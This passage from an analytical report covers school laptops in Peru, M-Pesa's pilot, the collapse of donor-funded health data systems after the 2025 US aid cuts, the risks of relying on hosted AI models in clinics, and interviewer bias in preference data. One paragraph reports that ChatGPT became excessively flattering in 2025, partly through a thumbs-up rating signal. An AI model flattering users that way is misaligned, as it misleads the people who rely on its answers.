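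Ames also looked for successes and found a handful of children who had learned to program, kept photo blogs or picked up technical skills. In every case an adult, usually a mother or an aunt, had encouraged them, and many already had a computer at home. This pattern fits Toyama's amplification thesis, and an average over hundreds of schools would have hidden it. English was an obstacle even for these children, because most programming languages and much of the internet used it.

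Ames's explanations from Paraguay may not all apply to rural Peru. The dead batteries and overloaded connections, for example, were problems in a project that had internet access. Still, evidence from both countries shows that children programmed little and teachers seldom used the laptops.

### What the programme's defenders reply

In *An Alternative Reading of the IADB Study on Peru's OLPC Implementation*, Becerra objects that the evaluators judged the programme by maths and language scores, when raising them was never its main aim. He wanted to widen children's options, and he points to their computer skills and the cognitive gains. Ibarrarán (2012), one of the evaluators, instead calls maths and language the programme's "declared objective" in *And the jury is back*.

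The follow-up makes this dispute less important, because the programme did poorly by Becerra's standard as well. He was convinced that skills learned on the XO would transfer easily to other computers. Four years in, pupils in the laptop schools were only slightly better at using ordinary PCs, a difference that could be due to chance, and no better at using the internet. They were also no more likely to go to university, but only 6% of pupils in these schools went on to higher education, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

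In *Claudia Urrea's Reaction to IDB's OLPC Peru Evaluation*, Urrea, OLPC's director of learning, argues that a trial of this size sacrifices detail. The usage records covered only each child's last four sessions, and the trial could not record remarkable work by individual teachers. She also thinks that the ability to reason and communicate will serve children better than facts memorised for a test. These are good reasons to add fieldwork like Ames's. But the cognitive gains that she and Becerra rely on did not show up clearly in the second set of schools, and a few outstanding teachers did not raise the average result.

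A different defence is that Peru never tried OLPC's model properly, since so many laptops stayed at school. Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues tested home use separately in *Home Computers and Child Outcomes* (2013), giving about 1,000 XO laptops to primary pupils in Lima. Cueto and colleagues count this study among the experiments that found no short-term educational effect.

### How M-Pesa's makers learned what people wanted

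*M-PESA* (Hughes and Lonie, 2007), an account by two of the people who built the service, is more complicated than the popular story. In the popular story, a phone company built a tool for repaying small loans and was surprised when customers used it to send money to one another.

Nick Hughes worked for Vodafone, the British parent group of Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile network. He won almost £1 million from a British government fund, an amount Vodafone matched, and held workshops in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. The team asked participants to assume that the technology could do anything, then to name the biggest obstacles to their business or to wider access to finance. Hughes lists banks, small-loan organisations, technology suppliers, charities and regulators as guests, but no customers. The team chose to work on loan repayments with Faulu Kenya, a small-business lender. Its borrowers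 met weekly in groups of about 20 and gave their cash to a treasurer, who carried it to a bank, sometimes a long bus ride away, with a few members as bodyguards.

The pilot began in October 2005 with nearly 500 borrowers in central Nairobi, the city's Mathare slum and the town of Thika. Each got a free phone and a few dollars of credit. The phone menu already let them send money to another person, so they did not invent that use.

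Susie Lonie, who ran the M-Pesa pilot in Kenya, could see every transaction on a screen. The team guessed at the reasons for unusual ones, then sent researchers to ask people. Some customers were repaying other people's loans in return for services. Businesses were paying each other, and larger ones used M-Pesa as a safe after the banks closed for the night. Travellers between Nairobi and Thika deposited cash before they left and withdrew it when they arrived. One woman sent her husband the bus fare home after thieves robbed him. The team also learned why people kept losing their SIM cards. About half of them already had a phone, so they carried the M-Pesa card in a wallet and swapped it in when they needed it. Once the team put M-Pesa on customers' own numbers, losses almost stopped and transactions rose.

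Borrowers liked repaying by phone, too, but the lender, Faulu, struggled. Its clerks printed the electronic records and retyped them, and borrowers stopped coming to the weekly meetings that Faulu valued. *The Safaricom M-PESA Pilot Test* (Cracknell, 2015), by a consultant from MicroSave, a firm that worked on the pilot, adds that Faulu had to reconcile two sets of books because some members still paid in cash. The shops that handled deposits and withdrawals could not have earned enough from loan repayments alone.

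Safaricom dropped loan repayment and launched M-Pesa in March 2007 with the slogan "Send Money Home". The slogan came from a workshop with Safaricom's commercial staff. Nearly every Kenyan Lonie worked with already sent money to relatives in the countryside, often with a traveller or in a disguised parcel on a bus. More than 20,000 people registered in the first month.

The case therefore supports both watching people and asking them. Before the pilot, the team had mainly asked institutions, which answered from an institutional point of view. A survey of ordinary Kenyans could probably have found the demand for sending money home. Watching revealed things that nobody would have thought to ask about, such as the SIM cards in wallets and the overnight safe, but the team then had to ask customers what the patterns meant. The developers of a clinic chatbot could do the same with its message logs.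 If many women stopped replying as soon as the chatbot told them to visit the clinic, the developers could see from the logs that something was wrong, but they would have to ask the women whether the reason was the bus fare, the queue or the chatbot's wording.

Watching users also leaves out everyone who is not a user. For the pilot, Faulu picked the groups most likely to cope with a phone and left the others for later. M-Pesa's stated target was people without bank accounts, but *Mobile Payments go Viral* reports a 2008 survey of 3,000 people in which 72% of M-Pesa users had a bank account, compared with 36% of non-users. Users also spent 65% more than non-users.

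### What trials and case histories can show

Case histories are poor at showing what would have happened without an intervention. The share of Peruvian second-graders who met the national maths standard rose from 14% in 2009 to 34% in 2016. Someone who studied a single laptop school over those years might well have seen its results improve and credited the laptops. Only the comparison schools show that something else caused the improvement.

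Trials have the opposite weakness, because they measure only what the researchers chose in advance. If researchers had run a trial of M-Pesa in 2006 and looked only at how cheaply Faulu collected its loans, they would probably have judged it a failure. The Peruvian trials also tested only one package, which included a laptop for each child and a short course for teachers but no curriculum software. They are not evidence of how a different package would have done, or of how AI tutors would do, since those come with a way of teaching built in.

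The choice of which cases to write about can also bias the evidence. Ames picked a project that OLPC's supporters admired, so its troubles are more informative than those of a project that everybody expected to fail. Supporters of school laptops can point instead to Uruguay, where steady government funding kept the programme running. An early comparison of 27 schools there found gains in maths and language, but a later study by the economist Yanguas, which Cueto and colleagues cite, found no effect on high-school graduation.

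M-Pesa is famous because it succeeded, and its makers had good reason to think well of their methods. But they published their account in 2007, soon after the launch, before they could know how large the service would become. Cracknell considers the careful pilot one of the least recognised reasons for the success, but also lists Safaricom's market dominance and trusted name, a helpful regulator and high literacy. Vodafone and others later wrongly assumed that the Kenyan product would work almost anywhere. In Afghanistan, the use that caught on was paying salaries to people in remote places.

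Suppose 100 companies piloted mobile money, half of them watched their customers closely, and 5 in each half succeeded. Watching customers would have made no difference, but someone who read only about a famous success from the half that watched might conclude that it did. To find out whether watching helps, researchers would also have to study the forgotten pilots and count how many of those companies watched their customers just as closely.

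## Maintenance and dependency: pilots that ended and systems that went offline

Pilot projects had multiplied in Uganda by January 2012, when its Ministry of Health halted new eHealth projects (health services that use computers or phones). Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD, says the halt applied to all new projects unless officials approved them. According to *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment*, the pilots were largely uncoordinated, and the government wanted rules so that public and donor money would benefit the whole population.

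In defending the ban, *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* (McCann, 2012) explained that aid organisations had good reasons to choose Uganda, which had wide phone coverage, a capital that expatriates found comfortable and a north that badly needed help. But a ban only stops projects from starting and provides no money to keep the good ones running. ICTworks, a website about technology in development, later reported another Ugandan moratorium on digital health pilots and wondered whether it would achieve more than the first.

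### Why pilots stop

Most grants pay for building something, but most of the cost of keeping it running comes later. Suppose a charity receives $300,000, spends $200,000 developing a health chatbot and uses the rest to run it for two years at $50,000 a year. In the third year the chatbot still costs $50,000 for messages, hosting, repairs and salaries, but the district hasn't budgeted for it. The programmer's contract has also ended, and she can easily find another job. Without her knowledge of the software, a fault she would have fixed in an hour may stop the service for good.

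Different donors also build separate systems. In 2002, Uganda adopted the World Health Organization's framework for tracking diseases. According to ICTworks, PEPFAR (the American HIV programme) and the Global Fund then funded similar frameworks for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. If these systems do not connect, a nurse may have to enter the same patient's data more than once, and each system needs its own upkeep. When one donor leaves, the others cannot simply take over its records.

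AI plans can repeat this mistake before anyone has built anything. Zimbabwe's national AI strategy, launched in March 2026, promises to digitise half of a national health records dataset. Vota (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe AI Strategy Doesn't Mention Existing Health Records* that the 73-page strategy never mentions Impilo, the electronic health record that the government began building in 2015 and that 1,254 health facilities now use. Vota expects the strategy to produce a second system. That isn't certain, because the strategy would leave sensitive data with the ministries that hold it, and engineers could still connect Impilo to the new platform.

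Little evidence exists on how often AI health pilots end when their grants do. *From pilot to policy* (2026) calls sub-Saharan Africa a "pilot graveyard" and describes AI tools in Kenya and Rwanda that were good at detecting tuberculosis on medical images, but hospitals struggled to pay for subscriptions and data storage once donor money ended. However, it is an opinion article that does not name the pilots or count how many survived. Two of the three works it cites on this point are about the tuberculosis toll of aid cuts, not AI pilots.

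At least one AI tool has stayed in use after its trial. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes, on patients who enrolled between April and July 2025. A year later, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported a Penda clinician's account of how the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect a few months earlier. Penda had its own patients, staff and income, and had built the tool into the record system its clinicians already used. A public clinic that received the same software from a charity might not have all of these advantages.

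### The American aid cuts of 2025

In 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid and then cancelled most of the programmes of its aid agency, USAID. This was a natural experiment in maintenance, an event that affects only some cases, without researchers choosing which. Within weeks, data systems with different owners, hosts and staff lost American funding.

Kenya's electronic medical records system, which public clinics use to manage patients' care, went offline when a USAID contractor had to stop work. The Kenyan government managed the system, but the contractor operated its server. *The Data Crisis Following USAID's Withdrawal* (Powell, Lagomarsino and Melamed, 2025) quotes a letter from Kenyan civil-society groups reporting that clinics across the country had gone back to paper registers. Nothing was wrong with the software, and clinics still wanted to use it, but the system's design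 had left the server under the control of a contractor whose funding could end suddenly.

The most hopeful evidence came from the network behind DHIS2, free open-source software that health ministries in more than 90 countries use to collect statistics from clinics. A centre at the University of Oslo develops it, and 23 local groups help ministries run it. After checking with these groups, the centre reported in *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (3 April 2025) that all the national systems were still online with local staff, while many systems tied to a single donor project had shut down. PEPFAR's global HIV database, for example, had gone offline almost overnight.

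The title of that article is a request for money, and the network has an obvious interest in the finding. Its central team depends largely on grants from global health funders, and the people who answered the survey earn their living supporting the systems they described. The survey was informal, and the article gives no country-by-country results. It does acknowledge, however, that in some places tuberculosis data stopped coming in because American project money had paid the staff who collected them, and that some national DHIS2 teams that depended entirely on US agencies were on furlough.

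The results were much worse in a Health Data Collaborative survey, which received 79 responses from 37 countries in February 2025. Only a third of the systems it covered were fully operational. According to DHIS2's article, 90% of the respondents were non-governmental bodies, which were more likely to run donor projects than national systems. So each survey mostly reached either people running national systems or people running donor projects, and nobody asked both groups the same questions.

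### Whether Kenya's national system failed too

Kenya is also the hardest case for the claim that every national system stayed up. Its national statistics system, the Kenya Health Information System (KHIS), runs on DHIS2 and is separate from the medical records. UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV and AIDS, published *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) on 1 April 2025, two days before the network's finding. It stated that KHIS "has been down" because of the cuts, hampering monthly reports on HIV services. On 4 April, UNAIDS was more cautious and mentioned only media reports that the data were inaccessible.

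Several later accounts say that KHIS failed, but they add less evidence than their number suggests. Talk Africa repeated UNAIDS, and TechCabal's *Africa’s digital dependency crisis* is an opinion piece that gives no source of its own for the outage. allAfrica's *East Africa* is more useful because it reports that Kenyan officials had complained of losing access to data since March, and that in May the health minister, Aden Duale, announced plans to move KHIS, the medical records and other systems from American servers to local ones.

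On the other hand, the DHIS2 network's article counted every national system as online, even though it mentioned that Kenya had lost its medical records. Mwananchi reported that a Kenyan government assessment listed KHIS among systems that "could be disrupted", which suggests KHIS was still working. But the same list included the lost medical records, so the wording is weak evidence.

The most likely explanation is that people in Kenya lost access to KHIS for part of March and April 2025 and later got it back. UNAIDS named a specific consequence, and its Kenyan office would have noticed missing HIV reports. The network's claim may also have been literally true if the server was running but users could not reach it. None of these accounts gives the date KHIS failed or the date it returned. Powell and Badiee (2026) later wrote in *A Year After USAID* that Kenya and Zambia "temporarily lost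 access" to critical health data systems, which they do not name.

If KHIS did fail, its open-source software, DHIS2, was not enough to protect it. Anyone may copy and run DHIS2, but according to allAfrica, USAID had helped build and host KHIS. Moving the server to Nairobi would not have helped either if an American contract had still paid for it. The ministry needed to be able to keep the system running with its own money and staff when the contract ended.

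Even that conclusion needs some caution, because the systems that survived differed from the others in more than ownership. A national statistics system collects totals from each clinic, perhaps once a month, and some clinics still send them on paper. It costs less to run than a patient record system that nurses need at every visit, and staff are less likely to notice if it goes down for a day. Governments may also have taken over the systems that were easiest to maintain.

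By 2026 several governments were trying to reduce their dependence. Senegal had adopted a strategy of keeping sensitive public data in the country, and other African governments were prioritizing local hosting. Powell and Badiee support this but warn that it can raise costs, reduce capacity and hold back innovation. Kenya continued to negotiate with the United States, whose aid cuts had left a gap of about $404 million in Kenya's health budget. In December 2025 the two governments signed a five-year, $1.6 billion health agreement that included data sharing. Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions after a consumer group sued.

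### How an AI service stops or changes

A clinic chatbot has all the weak points of an older system, and it also depends on a model that usually belongs to a company abroad, which can retire it. OpenAI tells developers that it regularly retires older models and promises at least six months' notice for generally available ones. When it retires a model, customers also lose any fine-tuned versions, which they have trained further on their own examples. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will also stop letting existing customers start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. If it retired a model after that date, a charity that had used the platform to teach that model the local words for pregnancy symptoms would lose its version and could not make another one there.

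A model can also change while it remains available. Developers can usually choose a dated version, which stays the same until the company retires it, or an undated name, which the company can switch to a newer version at any time. In 2026, a user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title of a "regression in non-English production voice agents" and compared an undated model name with a dated version. One complaint can't show how common such problems are, but they are likely to be hard to spot in a low-resource language, because few of the supplier's testers would speak it and the service would still seem to work.

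The model's price is probably a smaller danger than it looks. In the trial of AI Consult, the model cost $0.04 per patient, or $720 a year for a clinic that sees 60 patients a day, 300 days a year. A replacement that cost three times as much would add $1,440 a year, which could be more than a rural clinic can afford but is less than a nurse's annual pay in most countries. These figures leave out computers, internet access, training and the staff who maintain the software.

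Those costs are the larger problem when somebody donates the service. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. At AI Consult's rate, three years of model use in the 60-patient clinic would come to $2,160, or about 4% of the $50,000 available per clinic. Vota (2026), in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, objects that the published plans leave out who will pay in 2029 and who will own any model that Rwanda adapts with its own patients' data. Free model credits create the same difficulty, because while they last nobody has to find out whether the health ministry values the service enough to pay for it.

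Foreign hosting brings a risk that no supplier can remove. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21pm, and that evening the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply (Fortune, 2026; Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Anthropic disputes the government's reasons in its statement. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

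Losing a decision tool for 19 days would be serious for a clinic, but nobody has documented a clinic that lost a service. Fable 5 was only three days old when it was switched off, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The episode proves that a government can switch off a hosted model worldwide within hours, but it is weak evidence of how often that will happen to the older and cheaper models that health services tend to use.

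Finally, people may forget how to work without the tool. When Kenya's medical records system went offline, nurses could return to paper because they still knew how to fill in a register. A clinician who has relied on a computer for treatment guidelines for years may find it harder to go back. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the report of the Penda trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues warn that sustained reliance could erode clinicians' skills and call for research on designs that prevent it. The trial ran for about three months and did not measure skill loss. AI Consult's design may help, since clinicians write their own notes before the model checks them. A clinic could check for skill loss by switching the tool off for a few days each year and reviewing the quality of care on those days.

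### GPT-4o and the Kenyan clinics

AI Consult depends on a hosted model. As clinicians document a visit, the software sends their notes, without patient identifiers, to an OpenAI model (GPT-4o in the trial), which returns a green, yellow or red signal. In the trial, the tool proved safe but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in February 2026 but made no change for developers then (OpenAI, 2026). The company has been shutting down the developer versions one after another, according to its current schedule and an earlier edition, *Deprecations*. In early December 2026 developers could still use GPT-4o, but OpenAI planned to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

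| Version of GPT-4o | Notice given | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest (undated) | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| August 2024 and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down the last two versions, although its policy commits it to six unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. The schedule doesn't mention either reason. Three months is a short time for a company with engineers to adapt, and a clinic whose software came from a project that has ended would find it even harder.

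It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o the Kenyan clinics used. Agweyu and colleagues call it the "May 2025 release", but OpenAI lists no version with that date. If it was the undated version, the exact model from the trial has been unavailable since February 2026. If it was the August or November 2024 version, Penda could run it for a few more weeks. Michigan Public's report does not say which model the clinics use now.

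The trial results appeared in the summer of 2026, a year after the last patient enrolled, so doctors elsewhere will have had about half a year to act on them before the model becomes unavailable. OpenAI recommends replacing it with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which may well give better advice. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and have better safety filters, but they also say that performance depends on the specific model version. Some of the evidence should still apply, such as the finding that clinicians can work with an assistant that runs in the background. The safety finding applies less well because it is based on what doctors thought of the old model's advice.

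Penda could not repeat the whole trial for each new model. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. OpenAI suggests a cheaper check, sending typical requests to the old and new models and comparing the answers. If Penda did this with 1,000 stored sets of notes and the models gave substantially different advice on 80, Kenyan doctors would need to judge only those 80.

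Such a check would find common mistakes but miss rare ones. If the new model made a dangerous error once in every 2,000 visits, the chance of finding no example in 1,000 sets of notes would be (1 - 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. With 5,000 sets it would fall to about 8%. The check also couldn't test how clinicians would react to the new model. A more cautious model might show so many red warnings that busy staff stopped reading them, so Penda would need to monitor the first weeks after the switch closely. It would also have to run the comparison before 14 January, while both models still exist.

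### Hosted models, downloaded models and joint purchasing

A hosted model is the easiest to start with. The clinic needs only an internet connection, the supplier buys and repairs the computers, and small clinics can use very capable models for a few cents a visit. If doctors find that the model gives a wrong drug dose, the supplier can correct it everywhere at once. But the supplier can also change or retire the model. A clinic can limit the disruption by always requesting a dated version, keeping its own copy of its instructions and test cases, and trying out a second supplier before it needs one. Information about patients' symptoms may also be sent to servers under foreign law, and Vota points out that the Horizon 1000 announcements do not say where its model will run.

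Downloading a model removes the risk that a supplier will withdraw it. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) argues that nobody in Washington can turn off a model that is already on a health worker's phone. Evidence from testing the model also lasts longer, because the model a clinic tested in 2026 will be the same one in 2030.

Somebody still has to pay for the machine that runs the model. Vota imagines a community health worker in Rwanda with a version of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on a $40 smartphone. Even compressed to half a byte each, the standard Phi-4's 14 billion parameters would fill 7 gigabytes of memory, far more than such a phone has. A smaller model might fit but would probably contain less medical knowledge and support fewer languages. A district could instead put a larger model on a shared server, but the server would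 need steady electricity, spare parts and a technician.

A downloaded model has safety drawbacks because it runs independently of its supplier. It will keep recommending a malaria drug after the health ministry has changed its guidelines, unless somebody updates it on every phone. If it has a dangerous fault, no company can withdraw it, and perhaps nobody will be collecting the conversations that would reveal the fault. Users can also remove its safeguards. A ministry that chooses a downloaded model therefore needs permanent staff to take over the supplier's work of testing, monitoring and repair.

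Governments could also buy hosted models together. Vota argues that one small country has no leverage over a large technology company but twenty would have some. They could ask for a year's notice before the company retires a model, a fixed price, servers in the region, and the right to keep any model trained on their citizens' data. They could also share the cost of testing each new version, which would be especially useful for languages spoken in several countries.

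Nobody has yet shown that this works for AI. Twenty governments would take a long time to agree, and a farming ministry in Senegal and a hospital in Malawi may need different things. One contract could make twenty countries depend on the same model, so a single bad update would reach all of them on the same day. No contract with a company could have prevented the shutdown of June 2026, because a government ordered it.

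The three approaches can be combined. A health service could use a hosted model for daily work, bought jointly if possible, and keep a small downloaded one for emergencies, limited to a few tasks such as recognising danger signs in pregnancy. Staff would have to practise with the backup and with paper, and the service's yearly budget would have to include both. A ministry that can't afford this from its own funds could start with fewer clinics and find out what the service costs before a donor leaves.

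## Experiments on asking people what they think of a technology

A health service that has to replace a retired model could ask patients to compare the old and new models' answers, but they may favour whichever answers they think the questioner favours. Researchers call this response bias, and it can be strong enough to hide an obvious difference in quality. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured it in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India, for their paper *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human-computer interaction).

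### The Bangalore experiment

The interviewees were 250 male drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and 200 male students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate institute. The drivers earned $5 to $10 a day and usually had some high-school education. Both interviewers were female graduate students. One was a white foreigner who had spent about a month in Bangalore. The other was Indian, had grown up in the neighbourhood where the interviews took place, and spoke Kannada, the local language. The drivers spoke little English, so the local interviewer translated for the foreign one.

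Each man watched the same 21-second music clip on two identical phones. The interviewer told him that one of the phones used "my new player", then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. The correct answer was that they looked the same.

In a second experiment, the video the interviewer claimed as hers was visibly worse, with a resolution of 120 by 90 pixels instead of 640 by 480 and half as many frames per second. Dell and colleagues also showed this pair to other men without the interviewer claiming either video. They interviewed 50 men for each combination and randomized the order of the videos. The table gives the number who chose the interviewer's video, the other video and "the same", in that order. Where nobody claimed a video, the first number is for the degraded one.

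| Group and interviewer | Identical videos | One video degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer | 35 / 7 / 8 | 27 / 19 / 4 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 / 9 / 22 | 18 / 29 / 3 |
| Drivers, nobody claims a video | not tested | 4 / 38 / 8 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 / 11 / 14 | 10 / 38 / 2 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 / 14 / 12 | not tested |
| Students, nobody claims a video | not tested | 1 / 47 / 2 |

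When the two videos were identical, 35 of the drivers who faced the foreign interviewer chose her video and 7 chose the other. Across all four groups, 103 men chose the interviewer's video, 41 chose the other, and only 56 correctly said the videos were the same.

When nobody claimed the degraded video, 4 drivers chose it and 38 chose the better one. When the foreign interviewer claimed it, 27 chose it and 19 didn't. A margin of 27 to 19 could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that drivers as a group would pick the degraded video to please a foreigner. But the change from 4 against 38 is far too large to be due to chance. A team would have reported a slight preference for the degraded video if it had sent only the foreign interviewer, and the opposite if it had sent only the local one.

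Asking the men to explain their choices did not expose the bias. One student praised the frame rate and resolution of a video that was identical to the other, and a driver said the colours were too light on the other phone. Dell and colleagues conclude that the men seemed to believe what they said. That is hard to know, because a polite person asked to explain a choice would feel obliged to give a reason, even one he did not believe. Whether or not the men were sincere, their detailed and confident reasons were not evidence of a real difference.

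### Limits of the experiment

All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, so the results may not apply to other combinations, such as a man asking a pregnant woman about a health chatbot. Drivers who met the foreign interviewer also faced a translator, and Dell and colleagues could not separate the effect of her foreignness and status from the effect of the translation. Because there was only one interviewer of each kind, the two women's personal manner may also have affected the answers. The script described the interviewer's player as both new and hers, so some men may have assumed it was better because it was newer.

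The evidence that a foreign interviewer causes more bias than a local one is weaker than the evidence for bias in general. In the first experiment, drivers preferred the foreign interviewer's video by 35 to 7 and the local interviewer's by 19 to 9, but the difference between these results was not statistically significant. The difference in the second experiment was barely significant (p = 0.049). Both tests leave out the men who answered "the same". If they are counted in the first experiment, 70% of drivers chose the foreign interviewer's video and 38% chose the local interviewer's, a difference that chance would produce fewer than 3 times in 1,000. This recount supports the idea that the foreign interviewer had a larger effect, although nobody planned it before seeing the data.

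### Turning biased answers into reward scores

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Dell and colleagues. Suppose a developer used the drivers' choices as preference data and left out the "same" answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the difference between two scores to the probability of each choice, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. For the identical videos and the foreign interviewer, it is

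ln(35/7) = ln 5 ≈ 1.6,

although the true gap is zero. For the degraded video, the gap is ln(4/38), or about -2.25, when nobody claims it and ln(27/19), or about 0.35, when the foreign interviewer does. Her claim therefore raised its score by about 2.6, enough to turn a clearly worse product into a slightly better one.

With so few men, these figures are imprecise. The first could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4 and the second from 1.4 to 3.8, so a developer could not correct the data by subtracting a standard amount of bias. Interviewing 10,000 drivers in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Later training can also magnify the error, as in the example of the swollen feet. With β again at 0.1, a score gap of ln 5 would make the favoured answer 5^10, or almost 10 million, times as likely as the other.

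On this scale, the students look almost as biased as the drivers. The foreign interviewer's claim raised the degraded video's score among students by ln(10/38) - ln(1/47), or about 2.5. That figure depends heavily on the one student who chose the degraded video when nobody claimed it. If two had chosen it, the shift would have been 1.8. Still, the students may have chosen the better video more often than the drivers did because they saw the difference more clearly, not because they cared less about pleasing the interviewer.

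A reward model's input doesn't include what people said about an answer, so identical answers get identical scores. The bias does harm when the answers the interviewer favours share another feature. Suppose field workers introduce one version as "our new chatbot", and it writes longer answers. People choose it to be polite, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The developers then train the chatbot to write at length for everyone, including women who pay for mobile data or read slowly.

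If the interviewer instead claimed the better and the worse video equally often, at random, the reward model would still learn which video is better, but it would underestimate the gap between their scores. Suppose her claim always adds 2.6 to the score of the video she claims. Then 41% of drivers choose the better video when she claims the worse one, and 99% choose it when she claims the better one. The average is 70%, compared with 90% when she claims neither, so the reward model would put the score gap at about 0.9 instead of 2.25.

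### From interviews to ratings in an app

The Bangalore results may exaggerate the problem for the many people who supply preference data without an interviewer present. But people in low-income settings are more likely to have one. Someone who cannot read needs another person to read two answers aloud or play recordings of them, and that person often works for the organisation that built the chatbot.

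Evidence on how low-income users rate chatbots is mostly indirect. *WASHtsApp* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot about clean water and hygiene for rural Africa. After trying it, 77 people filled in a questionnaire. The researchers dropped six for inconsistent answers, and the rest gave the chatbot clearly positive scores. But in four comments, respondents asked for a way to download WhatsApp statuses, the short-lived posts that users share with their contacts. This suggests that some people had confused the chatbot with WhatsApp, and their high scores may partly reflect that they already liked WhatsApp. In four other comments, respondents complained that the chatbot used too much mobile data, so people did not hold back all criticism.

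*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) studied how 20 community health workers in rural India reacted to a chatbot for practising conversations with patients. It warns that their favourable first reactions may not lead to active use. Nineteen of the 20 already knew of another WhatsApp chatbot that answers clinical questions, and one said that health workers did not have enough money to use WhatsApp to inform people. A person who tries a chatbot during a researcher's visit does not have to consider that cost.

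Users may also be polite to the machine. In *Culture and International Usability Testing*, Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones cite research by Cliff Nass which found that even experienced computer users apply social rules to computers. But people do not defer to everything that sounds official. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), many participants in urban India rejected advice that followed medical guidelines and preferred advice that matched the care they were used to. Their preferences moved towards the guidelines when the chatbot put its advice in context. People can sincerely prefer worse medical advice, and removing response bias would not change that.

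Ratings in an app have a different weakness, because people reward answers that please them. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, recall that OpenAI made ChatGPT excessively flattering in 2025 and said one of the causes was a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Frik and colleagues also reviewed the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found unclear wording and buttons that were hard to spot. They tested their own design on 13 eBay users in the United States, so it is unknown whether it would suit a farmer who shares a basic phone. People probably feel less pressure to please an interviewer when they rate answers in an app, but their ratings are not necessarily a better guide to what helps them.

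### Hiding who made what

Concealing who made each option has the most direct evidence behind it, because Dell and colleagues tested it. When the interviewer claimed neither video as their own, 38 of 50 drivers chose the better one. Evaluations of AI systems can also conceal which system produced each output. In *Context-aware Code Summary Generation* (2024), for example, researchers asked people to compare descriptions of computer code, shown in random order, without telling them which system had written each one.

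Blinding works well for collecting preference data. A charity can show a patient two unlabelled answers from its own chatbot, and politeness gives her no reason to choose one over the other. The interviewer should not know which answer comes from the new version either, because the interviewer's voice may reveal it. Blinding is much harder when the interviewer asks whether people want the chatbot at all, since they usually know who brought it.

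### Choosing a local interviewer

A local interviewer reduced the bias in Bangalore but did not remove it. When she did the interviewing, 18 drivers still chose the degraded video, compared with 4 when nobody claimed it. The choice of interviewer made little difference among students, who shared a language and a similar status with both women.

Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones found a larger effect among 16 Indian graduate students in the United States. They planted faults, such as missing links and a black background (inauspicious in Indian culture), in a copy of an Indian charity's website. Half of the students then discussed the site with an Indian interviewer and half with an American. Those who spoke to the Indian interviewer reported more problems and rated the site lower. They also mentioned that saffron, the new background colour of the home page, is on India's flag, while the others discussed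 the colours without mentioning India. The evidence is weak because there were only eight students in each group and one interviewer of each nationality. The Indian interviewer had also chatted with the students about their home states, which may have helped them speak freely.

A foreigner's presence can affect people's behavior differently from village to village. Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015), in *The white-man effect*, ran games in 60 villages in Sierra Leone in which players decided how much money to give away. Players gave 19% more when a white foreigner was present. But in villages with more experience of aid, they gave less in the foreigner's presence and were more likely to think the games were a test of whether they deserved aid. A foreign team asking about a chatbot might therefore hear exaggerated praise in some villages and exaggerated hardship in others.

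Local interviewers can also have a stake in the answers. Dell and colleagues cite a study from Indonesia in which patients withheld criticism from government workers collecting opinions in health centres. Patients would probably also hold back if their own nurse asked whether they liked the clinic's chatbot.

### Asking about events

The Indonesian study suggested asking patients what had happened to them instead of what they thought. An interviewer might ask a woman when she last used the chatbot, what it told her to do and whether she went to the clinic. Her answers are easier to check against records, and she does not have to criticise anyone.

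This remedy is sensible, but there is little evidence for it, because the Indonesian researchers proposed it without comparing the two kinds of question. People can also misreport facts when they have a reason to. In *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023), researchers running an aid trial in Afghanistan worried that people might exaggerate their hardship to get more aid, or their wellbeing to persuade policymakers to expand the programme. A woman who thinks clinic staff will scold her for ignoring the chatbot's advice may say she followed it.

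### Planting a worse option

A team can also include a few pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, such as a garbled reply to a harmless question. If half the participants prefer the garbled answer when the interviewer seems to favour it, the team knows not to trust their other choices.

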